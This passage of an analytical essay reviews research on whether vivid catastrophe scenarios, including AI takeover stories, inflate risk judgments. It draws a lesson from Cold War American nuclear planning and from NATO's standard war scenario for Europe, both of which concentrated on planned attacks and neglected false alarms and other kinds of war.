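The full paper, reprinted in a 2012 collection as *Fault Trees*, also reports that adding detail to a branch had only a small effect on people's estimates, but splitting a branch in two made that type of problem seem more important. This is evidence against a simple explanation based on vividness, because listing problems separately mattered more than describing them richly. Splitting misuse into several kinds of attack would therefore probably raise people's estimate of its total probability.

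Adding scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes how specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many mutually exclusive outcomes that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most. This is some of the best evidence that scenarios can distort expert judgment. But if every estimate rises by the same proportion, each scenario's share of the total stays the same, and dividing by the total corrects the error. The shares become wrong only when some estimates rise by a larger proportion than others, which is likely if experts have worked through only a few scenarios in detail.

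### Whether vividness persuades

When Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vivid information in 1982, they found little support for a general vividness effect. People given a concrete, colourful message were often no more persuaded than people given a dull one. But *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people process vivid information, treats it as established that such information always has too much influence, and cites several experiments as evidence.

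Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agree that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but add that it can strengthen or weaken a favourable attitude. They suggest that vivid material brings more related information to mind, and that the effect depends on whether this information is favourable. For example, a frightening story about robots might remind one reader of real accidents and another of bad films. The evidence was still mixed thirty years later, when Blondé and Girandola (2016) statistically pooled earlier experiments in a meta-analysis titled *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

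These studies mostly measured persuasion, not judgments of probability. Someone can think an event more likely after imagining it without changing their mind about what to do. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in two experiments with about 1,900 people. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, while others read an expert's story on the same issue.

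In the experiment on cuts to science funding, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, but changed policy attitudes by only 0.16. In the experiment on cyberattacks against satellites, the effects were 0.38 and 0.54, so the effect on policy attitudes was more than three times as large even though the effect on how close the risk felt was almost the same. The comparison for science funding is also imperfect, because the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the participants' own stories were about a delayed medical appointment.

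Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story increased closeness by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 among the rest. Its effect on attitudes was 0.32 in the first group and close to zero in the second. If AI scenarios work the same way, they should affect newcomers far more than people who have spent years on the subject.

### Reading about AI catastrophe

Recent experiments have found that reading about AI risk shifts people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Ninety-seven of them read articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These articles substantially changed their views. The other participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms,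 such as how models "think". The human terms had little or no effect. Content evidently mattered more than style, though human terms are only one way to make a text vivid.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

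The effect is therefore real but small, about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so their answers mixed probability with ability. Headlines are also a weak test of vividness, because a reader of *AI 2027* spends much longer with a story that has characters, dates and a plot.

A live event produced a larger change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after the event. Soares gave a talk based on the book about AI extinction that he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a moderated conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose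 from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The rise was 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten people who described themselves as experts, eight did not change their answers and two lowered theirs, for an average fall of 4 points.

This was not a controlled experiment. Every respondent attended the same event, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard. The talk also made an argument, and a newcomer who hears a good argument ought to change their estimate, so the rise isn't evidence of bias. The pattern across levels of knowledge is more useful because it matches what Ashkinaze and colleagues found with other topics.

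Together, these experiments support the claim that stories of catastrophe make lay people rate the danger higher, usually by a modest amount. There is less evidence on specialists. The forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's country experts, all professionals, gave inflated estimates after considering scenarios they were given. AI researchers already know the takeover stories, so hearing one again probably has little effect. Vividness may have influenced them when they first encountered the idea. In the 2020 survey, most respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" over time, which fits this explanation, but they may equally have been responding to new evidence.

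### Repetition and crowding out

The claim that people remember vivid material better has more support than the claim that it persuades them. When people picture a series of verbal cues and take a surprise memory test half an hour later, they are better at recalling the cues they pictured most vividly.

Repetition is harder to study, but newspapers provide some evidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of reports about causes of death in two American newspapers, covering alternate months over a year. The one in Eugene, Oregon, ran 329 articles about homicides and none about deaths from diabetes. People's estimates of deaths across all the causes closely followed the newspapers' coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 after controlling for the true number of deaths. These correlations can't show whether the coverage shaped people's beliefs or editors printed what readers already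 cared about.

Scientists' own warnings can spread in the same way. In the 1970s, researchers working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, drew attention to a remote risk that new organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues quote an account of the debate that followed: "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received." Many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and leaders in the field soon regretted raising it.

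An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* sees a similar pattern in AI. The academic said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain such good stories that the emergence of AGI is "a very easy thing to talk about", which does not make it the greatest risk. This is a plausible account of how a scenario becomes standard among specialists, who also have to explain their work to funders, journalists and students. But it is one person's opinion, and testing it would require measuring whether researchers cite and retell vivid threat models more often than dull ones of similar quality.

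Critics usually care most about vivid scenarios crowding out other risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about AI extinction of obsessing over "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". The same year, a *Nature* editorial made the related complaint that talk of a future AI doomsday was displacing discussion of present risks.

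Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this complaint. If it were right, people who read the extinction headlines should have worried less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause such harms 0.18 points higher on the five-point scale. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, neither rating changed significantly. People in every group there thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

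*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on these results, argues that concern about one AI danger generally increases concern about others. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that a few headlines about extinction do not reliably reduce other worries.

Extinction may not be the most gripping subject for the public, because an AI takeover, though dramatic, is remote from most people's lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had more potential to mobilise them than messages about existential risk.

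None of this settles whether takeover scenarios crowd out other work among specialists. A person can become more worried about extinction and unemployment at the same time, but research time is limited. If a laboratory has ten safety researchers and assigns eight of them to deception and biological weapons, only two are left for everything else, however worried all ten may be about gradual loss of control. With a fixed budget, this crowding out happens whether the laboratory chose its priorities because they were vivid, because they were probable or because it knew how to test for them.

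## How American nuclear planners chose their attack scenarios

American planning for nuclear war offers better evidence than experiments on vividness of how an organisation comes to study the same kind of scenario year after year, and of the harm this does. The experiments last an hour or two and test individual readers, so they can't show either. The planners had no past cases to learn from, because no two countries had ever attacked each other with nuclear weapons, so they relied on scenarios. The US government has since declassified enough of their work to show which ones they chose.

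### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

Between 1955 and early 1965, the small, highly secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated what a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would do to the United States. It reported to the National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and military policy with senior officials. "Net" referred to the balance left after both sides had attacked. The National Security Archive, a private research group, spent more than 12 years obtaining summaries of the subcommittee's reports, which appear in its *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

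The staff presented its first report in October 1955. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955), staff members played Kremlin war planners and prepared two attacks for 1958. One came without warning, and the other gave American forces time to go on full alert. Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the subcommittee, cautioned that the conclusions rested on assumptions, and that someone could quite reasonably change those assumptions and get different answers. The staff named five variables that could alter the results (the Soviet stockpile, fallout, the psychological effect on the public, advance warning and the state of American forces), but did not include the reason the war began.

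The table shows the scenarios in seven of the annual reports.

| Report | Year of the war | Scenario | Who strikes first | Estimated American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1958 | One attack without warning and one against forces on full alert | Soviet Union | Not in the minutes |
| 1957 | 1960 | Four attacks: without warning or against full alert, on military or mixed targets | Soviet Union | 46–85 million |
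| 1958 | 1961 | One surprise attack | Soviet Union | 50 million within a year |
| 1959 | 1962 | One attack after 48 hours of alert | Soviet Union | 60 million within a year |
| 1961 | 1963 | One surprise attack, opening with missiles from submarines | Soviet Union | 48–71 million outright |
| 1962 | 1965 | A war in Vietnam and Laos that grows into a general war, in two versions | Each side once | Millions |
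| 1963 | 1964–68 | Ten wars, two for each year, with both sides already on alert | Each side five times | 63–134 million |

The National Security Archive describes the 1957 cases differently, as three surprise attacks on forces at different levels of readiness and one on forces at nearly full alert. The table leaves out the 1956 report, but a staff paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff shows that it also included a surprise attack, with a 14-hour nuclear exchange.

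These scenarios were specific. In the 1958 report, the war starts at midnight Washington time on the night of 14–15 May 1961, when two hidden bombs explode, one in Soviet diplomatic premises in the capital and one in the offices of the Soviet delegation to the United Nations in New York. Eight bombers disguised as British airliners have passed through American radar undetected. Over the next 30 hours, 553 nuclear weapons explode in or near the United States. Twelve million people die at once, and the vice-president and the secretary of the interior are almost the only senior members of the federal government to survive.

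The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (1958) played out its war scenario only once, with one Soviet plan against one American plan. The staff needed exact times and targets to calculate the damage, but each detail made that exact scenario less likely to occur. A single run also can't show how much the result depended on any of those details.

The same staff also reviewed the reports since 1954, found similar conclusions in each, and argued that this "persistent recurrence" supported their validity. The recurrence is weak evidence because the earlier teams had also assumed a large Soviet attack, so they would have reached similar conclusions even if some other kind of war had been more likely.

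### What varied and what stayed fixed

The seven reports describe 21 wars. In the nine from before 1962, the planners mainly varied the amount of warning. Five of the nine are surprise attacks in the strict sense, with no warning, and four come after an alert. In all nine, the Soviet Union decides to attack first, on a large scale and according to a plan.

From 1962 the planners also varied which side struck first. *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012), a history of American investment in forecasts and scenarios, claims that the United States was never the aggressor in such exercises. The National Security Archive disputes this, because the United States strikes first in six of the last 12 simulated wars, to pre-empt a Soviet attack. Whether that counts as aggression depends on whether the warning of the Soviet attack is accurate.

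The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) states its fixed assumptions. To make the years comparable, the staff held constant both sides' strategies, alert levels, advance warning and approach to choosing targets, while forces and weapon performance changed from year to year. They did not define the events that had put both sides on alert.

This narrow design, a comparison of ten similar wars, was a good way to find out whether striking first would help. In the 1964 war, an American first strike cuts the Soviet attack by 74%, from 2,584 megatons to 662, but cuts American deaths by only 32%, from 93 million to 63 million. By 1968, a Soviet first strike kills 134 million Americans. President Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and that striking first no longer offered an advantage.

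The 1963 report also assumes throughout that neither side launches missiles because of a warning. Each waits until an enemy weapon has exploded on its own territory, which excludes from the study any war started by a false alarm. As the published summaries describe them, none of the 21 wars begins through an accident, a false alarm or a launch without orders.

### Why they studied planned attacks

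Most of the officials who heard these briefings remembered Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The ease of recalling it may have made another surprise attack seem more likely than it was. But Pearl Harbor was also good evidence that a government could start a war this way, as Germany had done against the Soviet Union six months earlier. Pearl Harbor plausibly influenced the subcommittee, but this is an inference.

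The wording of the assignment is better documented. The 1955 directive called for evaluations of the Soviet Union's capability, in a general war, to inflict "direct injury" on the United States. A National Security Council report by a predecessor of the subcommittee had used the same phrase in its title. Under the 1963 directive, the staff were to emphasise the damage the country would sustain. Someone who has to measure what an enemy could do will naturally study a large, well-planned attack, and does not have to consider how likely it is or what else might start a war.

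President Eisenhower also took part in the choice. After the 1957 briefing, he met the subcommittee to discuss which types of attack its future reports should assume. In June 1958 he approved a revised directive, reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC Report* (1958). That year's report had one scenario, down from four in the previous report.

The best reason for studying surprise attack came from Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND. In the early 1950s, he and his colleagues worked out that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground, especially at bases overseas. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" argued that deterrence depends on the part of the nuclear force that would survive an attack and could still strike back. In 1957 the Gaither committee, which advised Eisenhower on defence, had also made the vulnerability of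 the bombers its first concern. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the Joint Committee on Defense Production's reprint of the Gaither report, ranks the report and Wohlstetter's article among the documents that most influenced American strategy.

The planners' argument holds up well when judged by whether further study would change decisions. The 1958 staff calculated that the bombers on alert could take off if they had at least 15 minutes' warning. Without that warning, the Soviet Union might come out of the war stronger than the United States. An effective warning system could therefore reverse the outcome, and the planners would not have known this without studying a surprise attack in detail.

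Planned attacks are also easier to calculate than other wars. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, says analysts usually judged the danger of a first strike by calculating how many weapons each side would have left after an exchange, and treated a favourable balance as an incentive to attack. He calls such calculations mathematically elegant, because they need only a few measurable quantities, but objects that they omit fear, misunderstanding and desperation, which would probably matter more to a leader in a real crisis. Analysts can count bombers and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that an officer will misread a radar screen.

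### Kahn's wider range

Herman Kahn, a physicist who also worked at RAND, thought planners considered too few kinds of nuclear war. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) works through a series of world wars, past and imaginary, that differ in their weapons and how they begin. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he sorted the possible causes of nuclear war into four groups: accidents and false alarms, miscalculation in a crisis, deliberate attack, and provocation by a third country that wants the two powers to fight. *On Escalation* (1965) describes 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war.

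Before 1962, the wars in the subcommittee's scenarios all belong to Kahn's third group and start near the top of his ladder. The 1962 scenario is the first in which a smaller conflict, a North Vietnamese invasion, escalates to general war. Kahn's ideas may have influenced the staff, but the dates alone don't show it.

Kahn also insisted that nuclear wars could have enormously different results. One of his tables, which many readers found monstrous, runs from 2 million American deaths and economic recovery in one year to 160 million deaths and recovery in a hundred years. If outcomes vary that much, planners have good reason to study the whole range, as survey statisticians would when a class varies widely. The figures were guesses, though, and planners could not use Kahn's categories to determine which kind of war was most likely.

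Later lists are longer. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses 14 scenarios for how a war could start and suggests that they may cover the entire range. Davis wrote nine short stories that each end with one superpower attacking the other's homeland. In one, a submarine captain hears that his country is under attack, then loses contact with his superiors and fires his missiles without orders. In another, a limited strike meant as a signal looks like the start of an all-out attack. All nine take place during a crisis or a war, and most of the leaders act from desperation or fatalism.

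### What the planners left out

The subcommittee first briefed Kennedy on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Western access to Berlin. The briefing concerned a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963. Kennedy's remark to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," may have followed this briefing.

Surprise attack had by then shaped the country's war plan. After the 1958 report, Eisenhower had asked the subcommittee's staff which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. They recommended a mix of military sites and cities, which became the basis of the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62). In September 1961, the economist Carl Kaysen pointed out in a White House memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, that the plan suited a response to a massive Soviet attack but not the two situations that Berlin was likely to produce.

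The first was a false alarm. Kaysen imagined that the bombers flew for six hours before their commanders recalled them. By then about 55% of the force would have been launched, and the returning aircraft would need some eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. The Soviets could exploit that gap with a feint. Kaysen also feared that commanders who knew about the gap would hesitate to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country exposed.

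The other situation was a local defeat. If Soviet forces drove back three American divisions trying to reach Berlin, the president's next option would be a plan that was expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population and certain to bring retaliation. Kaysen doubted that any president would order it.

He proposed preparing a much smaller American first strike as an alternative. An annex to the memorandum sketches a low-altitude attack by 41 bombers on 88 military targets, which might kill fewer than a million people. The attack depended on the bombers arriving undetected, and the annex called for careful study of whether they could. Considering a wider range of scenarios exposed a weakness in the war plan, but it also gave officials a reason to prepare to strike first.

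The subcommittee turned to such problems late. In November 1963 its staff completed a study of how a nuclear war might end, which covered escalation from conventional fighting, and in 1964 they studied a military crisis in Western Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a former staff member recalled that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, became visibly angry during the briefing. The staff member guessed that McNamara saw the subcommittee as a challenge to his authority because it let the military send its analysis to the White House independently. The next day McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee on grounds of efficiency, and it soon ceased to exist.

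The planners also left out some of the weapons' effects. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden argues that American war planners calculated blast damage for decades while ignoring mass fires, which can destroy a much larger area. She attributes this to organisational habit, because planners already had data and methods for blast, so they improved those and came to think of fire as too unpredictable to calculate.

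In its 1958 report, the subcommittee estimated that fires would burn 169,000 square miles, or 5.7% of the country. But the National Security Archive describes this as one of the few explicit references to mass fires in the summaries. The 1963 staff admitted that they could count only the effects that were then known and measurable. The Atomic Energy Commission, which advised them on fallout, wanted more research into how radiation, burns, fires, poor food and a lack of medical care would combine.

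Nobody at the time knew how smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that it could block sunlight. The following year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and others calculated that the resulting cold, which they called a nuclear winter, could ruin harvests far from any target. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. If it were severe, the 1958 staff would have been wrong to expect that the surviving population could eventually regain its old standard of living. Nobody can blame them for missing this effect, but planners who had calculated how cities burn might have considered the smoke sooner.

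### The close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Accounts differ on how close he came to firing it. Davis's story about a submarine captain is much closer to this incident than anything in the subcommittee's reports.

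On 9 November 1979, screens at American warning centres showed what appeared to be a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise, which simulated the scenario planners favoured, had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off before staff checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov's strong expectation of what a surprise attack would look like probably helped prevent a disaster.

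All 21 of the subcommittee's wars begin with a decision to start a nuclear war, but none of the three incidents did. This is good evidence that the planners neglected a real danger. It is weaker evidence of which danger was greater, because close calls are easier to notice when they come from mistakes. A faulty satellite leaves a record and witnesses, while a leader who considers a surprise attack and decides against it may never tell anyone.

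### How the other side saw it

The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) describes how the Soviet Union and its allies thought NATO might first use nuclear weapons. CIA analysts found four main cases in Pact writings and exercises. NATO might strike early and massively, usually on the first day of the war. It might wait until it was about to lose its first main line of defence in West Germany, or until Pact forces reached the Rhine. Or it might not use nuclear weapons at all.

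Pact writers called the early massive strike the worst case and believed planning should start from it. The Pact prepared extensively for it and regularly included it in major exercises until 1979. Yet since 1962, no NATO exercise that the Pact analysed had included nuclear use so early. The CIA still concluded that this case did not dominate Pact planning. In most of their confidential writings, Pact writers expected NATO to begin with a small number of strikes against the forces attacking it.

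This seems healthier than the subcommittee's approach before 1962, because the worst case was only one of several scenarios. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the CIA was describing a large military alliance over two decades, while the subcommittee was a small staff with one assignment. Exercises also may not show what planners expect. Soviet missile forces often practised launching on the first day of a war, but the CIA thought they did so to train their crews, not because they expected a war to start that way.

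The Soviet leadership had several scenarios but still became suddenly preoccupied with one of them. Before 1981, Warsaw Pact sources treated an American nuclear attack outside a crisis as implausible. Between 1981 and 1985, the Soviet Union took the idea seriously enough to order its intelligence services to watch for signs of such an attack. The CIA could not tell how much of this reflected real fear, and thought military leaders might have promoted the scare based on their own worst-case assessments.

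### Whether the choice was wrong

American preparations for a Soviet surprise attack may have prevented one, so the fact that none came doesn't show that planners spent too much time on the scenario. A leader who expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack. The subcommittee repeatedly called for better warning and for nuclear forces that an enemy could not destroy on the ground. The United States built both, and by 1963 the staff judged that a Soviet first strike would have at best a limited ability to weaken the American response.

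Suppose these preparations cut the chance of a surprise attack from 3% a year to 0.3%. The chance of 30 years without an attack would then be 91%. It would also be 91% if the chance had been 0.3% a year all along and the preparations had made no difference. So we can't tell from the peaceful record alone whether the planners prevented a war or worried about the wrong one.

Probability estimates can't settle the matter either. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest. If skilled forecasters differ this much about one city and one month, nobody can say what share of the total danger surprise attack made up in 1958.

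The defence justifies studying surprise attack thoroughly, but not leaving out false alarms, because some preparations against surprise attack increase the danger from false alarms. By the 1970s, American satellites could give about 25 minutes' warning of an attack, enough time to launch missiles before the enemy's arrived. Launching on warning protects the missiles from a surprise attack, but it gives a president only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

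Submarines that an enemy can't find also protect the force, and a president who relies on them can wait before deciding whether to launch. A planner who considers only surprise attack may rate them about the same as a quick launch, since either ensures that the country can strike back. Their advantage is much clearer to a planner who has also studied false warnings.

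## The standard war in Europe, and how far the comparison with AI holds

American planners also had a standard scenario for conventional (non-nuclear) war. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, would invade West Germany, and the United States and its NATO allies would try to stop it near the border. For most of the Cold War, this was the main scenario officials used to decide how many divisions and aircraft the United States needed. It allows a better test of standard scenarios than the nuclear plans do, because American forces fought several wars while preparing for this one.

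### How one war came to set the size of the forces

In June 1950 the US Army was preparing for a single contingency, a third world war against the Soviet Union. Its planners expected that war to resemble the second. Air and sea power would hold off the enemy while the country raised an army of several million, which would then go overseas and win.

Within two years the focus was on Germany. In February 1952, NATO ministers meeting in Lisbon set a goal of 90 divisions and 9,000 aircraft by 1954, enough to counter a specified level of Soviet forces (Troxell, 1997, *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*). President Eisenhower wanted to cut spending, so he relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the missing divisions. Later presidents put more weight on conventional forces, and the number of wars they planned for kept changing.

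| President | Wars that American forces should be able to fight |
|---|---|
| Kennedy | Two and a half: a Soviet attack on Western Europe, a Chinese attack in Southeast Asia or Korea, and a smaller conflict elsewhere |
| Nixon | One and a half: a major attack in Europe or Asia, and a smaller conflict elsewhere |
| Reagan | A global war that might begin with a Soviet invasion of Iran, with central Europe still the dominant case |

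Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, knew that the next war might be one nobody had foreseen. He reasoned that forces able to cope with the most threatening wars should be able to cope with the others. The smaller wars were "lesser-included cases", which Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, counts among the most problematic terms used at the Pentagon during the Cold War.

The scenario had less influence on the final numbers than these standards suggest, and it was often used to justify forces as well as to calculate them. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019) draws on Eric Larson's RAND history of the scenarios behind American ground forces from 1945 to 2016. It argues that politics and budgets often mattered as much as strategic analysis, and that some guesswork entered at every step from scenario to requirement. It also argues that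 the United States arguably never had enough forces for all the wars on its list. Troxell notes that Nixon's advisers dropped the two-and-a-half-war standard partly because of this shortfall.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The plan for a world war allowed plenty of time to raise an army, but South Korea needed help within days, so in this respect the smaller war was harder than the larger one. The first American ground troops to fight came from occupation duty in Japan, and their anti-tank weapons could not stop the North's tanks. Many strategists later dismissed the war as an aberration.

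The United States had time to build up its forces in Vietnam and had more than 500,000 troops there by 1969, yet it failed to save South Vietnam. Two army officers later gave nearly opposite explanations. Andrew Krepinevich argued that the army had fought guerrillas with heavy firepower and large formations suited to a war in Europe, when it should have concentrated on protecting villagers. Harry Summers argued that it had focused too much on the guerrillas and too little on North Vietnam's regular army, which did win the war in 1975 with a conventional invasion. If Krepinevich is right, Vietnam needed a different kind of force, which counts against McNamara's reasoning. The war is weaker evidence against that reasoning if Summers is right, because the army then had a suitable force and used it badly.

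Neither war displaced the standard case for long. After Vietnam the army rebuilt its training and doctrine around the Soviet threat in Europe. Habit may explain part of this, but a defeat in Germany would also have harmed the United States far more than defeat in Vietnam did.

In 1991 the United States and its partners quickly defeated Iraq with forces they had built to fight the Warsaw Pact. Stout observes that this seemed to confirm the idea of the lesser-included case, because Iraq's army was like a smaller and less competent version of the Pact's. The three wars suggest that preparation for a large threat works against a smaller copy of it, but much less well against a war that moves at a different speed or calls for different skills.

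Troxell, an army colonel, takes a kinder view of the planners. He points out that secretaries of defence throughout the Cold War considered contingencies outside Europe, and that the forces were large and varied enough to respond to many of them. This is a fair answer to the charge that the planners had only one war in mind. But the ability to respond was evidently not enough, since the United States could respond on an enormous scale in Vietnam.

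About 95,000 Americans died in Korea and Vietnam, while the war in Germany that planners prepared for never happened. The preparations may have prevented it, as they may have prevented a surprise nuclear attack, so the death counts don't show that the planners had the wrong priorities. It is more useful to ask whether the standard scenario was a good guide even to the war it described.

### What was wrong with the baseline

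*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance* (Davis, 1988) examined that question for a study group that Congress had set up. Paul Davis had worked in the Pentagon office that developed the usual method, and then led a RAND centre that was trying to replace it. The centre aimed to use computer models in place of some or all of the human players in war games (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983, *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*). A game with human teams is slow and covers only one scenario. With computer players, analysts could run many scenarios and swap one model of the Soviet leadership ("Ivan 1") for another ("Ivan 2") to see what changed.

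Analysts using the older method gave every division a score, estimated how quickly each side's divisions would reach the front, and tracked the ratio between the two sides' totals. They considered a ratio below about 1.5 to 1 reasonably safe for NATO and a ratio of 2 to 1 quite worrying. Davis gives an example in which 40 NATO divisions and 60 Pact divisions are spread evenly over eight sectors, so NATO has 5 in each and the Pact has 7.5. The Pact then moves 20 divisions from quiet sectors to its main lines of attack. If there are three such lines, it has about 14 divisions against 5 on each, a ratio of 2.8 to 1, and if there are two, the ratio is 3.5 to 1. By a well-known rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3 to 1 at the point of attack, so even an overall ratio of 1.5 to 1 leaves NATO in danger unless it notices the move and shifts its own forces.

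The method required a scenario, and Davis objected to the one analysts normally used. It assumed that all the Soviet Union's allies would attack with enthusiasm, which was probably too pessimistic from NATO's point of view. It also assumed that all of NATO's members would mobilise together and smoothly, which was probably too optimistic for an alliance of independent countries reading ambiguous signs. Weapons and strategies would then work as expected. Davis called this a "bizarre mixture" of assumptions that lean in different directions, though people often treated it as a best estimate. He also thought too little was known for anyone to build a true best estimate that was worth much.

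Officials disagreed about how much warning NATO would have. According to Military Strategy Magazine, NATO assumed that relations would worsen for more than 20 days before fighting began. Yet in 1979 the American secretary of defence said privately that the Pact could concentrate 85 to 90 divisions against the centre of NATO's front in about 15 days.

### How easily the outcome flipped

Davis found that the result could depend on almost any of the details, so an imprecise baseline could do harm. The clearest example is the rate at which armies lose troops and equipment in battle. Evidence from the Second World War and the Arab–Israeli wars left this rate uncertain by a factor of at least two and probably three. An analyst could turn a Pact victory into a successful NATO defence by changing the rate within that range.

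A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a force can hold its sector as long as it keeps at least 60% of its original strength, and reinforcements arrive on day 15. If it loses 2% of its original strength a day, it still has 70% when they arrive, so it holds. If it loses 4% a day, it falls to 60% on day 10 and then gives way, about five days before the reinforcements arrive.

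Davis used to demonstrate the problem to audiences by starting with a war that NATO wins and explaining why it was plausible. He then changed one assumption at a time. NATO loses quickly with changes such as some allies mobilising late, a delay to an American corps that must collect its equipment in Europe, or a very successful first air attack by the Pact. Next he showed a war that the Pact wins by following Soviet doctrine exactly. That invasion turns into a disaster if NATO guesses the plan of attack, Pact troops fight 25% less effectively than expected, or the air attack fails.

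He admitted that NATO did well in fewer than half of his cases, but added that he didn't know what "half the time" meant, because nobody could say how probable each case was. His published charts were only illustrations, and he based the range of loss rates on his own unpublished work. His study therefore shows convincingly how fragile the results were, but provides little evidence of how often NATO would have lost.

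Later events support his doubts about standard assumptions. RAND analysts compared the invasion of Ukraine with their earlier war games of a Russian attack on the Baltic states. In the games, Russia prepared seriously and its ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders. In Ukraine, Russian commanders expected resistance to collapse, did not prepare for a hard fight and departed from their own planning principles. Russia might prepare better for a war against NATO, so the games were not necessarily wrong, but they left out a kind of mistake that a real attacker made. A separate RAND review of past wars between great powers found that predictions about who would fight and for how long were often wrong.

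Davis also found that the value of an improvement changed from scenario to scenario, which matters more to a planner deciding what to buy. He gives the example of a new weapon for attacking Pact forces on their way to the front. If both sides are racing to get there, delaying the enemy could be very valuable. If the Pact has had weeks or months to move its troops into place, few of them are still on the road and the weapon achieves much less. Two equally careful studies could therefore disagree about whether to buy the weapon if each assumed a different one of these wars.

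### Davis's alternative

Davis proposed exploring many scenarios instead of one baseline. He used "scenario" to cover political events, military plans, technical values such as loss rates, and even the equations in the model. He grouped the assumptions to be varied under four headings.

| Dimension | Examples of what can vary |
|---|---|
| Political and military setting | Number of regions at war, behaviour of allies on both sides, mobilisation times, preparations before mobilisation |
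| Strategy and tactics | Length of Soviet mobilisation, Soviet deception and line of attack, NATO's defence plan, use of air forces |
| Size and state of forces | Extra or fewer divisions, cuts under arms control, readiness, days of supply |
| Technical factors | Loss rates, effectiveness of aircraft and helicopters, fighting quality of each nation, losses at which a unit breaks |

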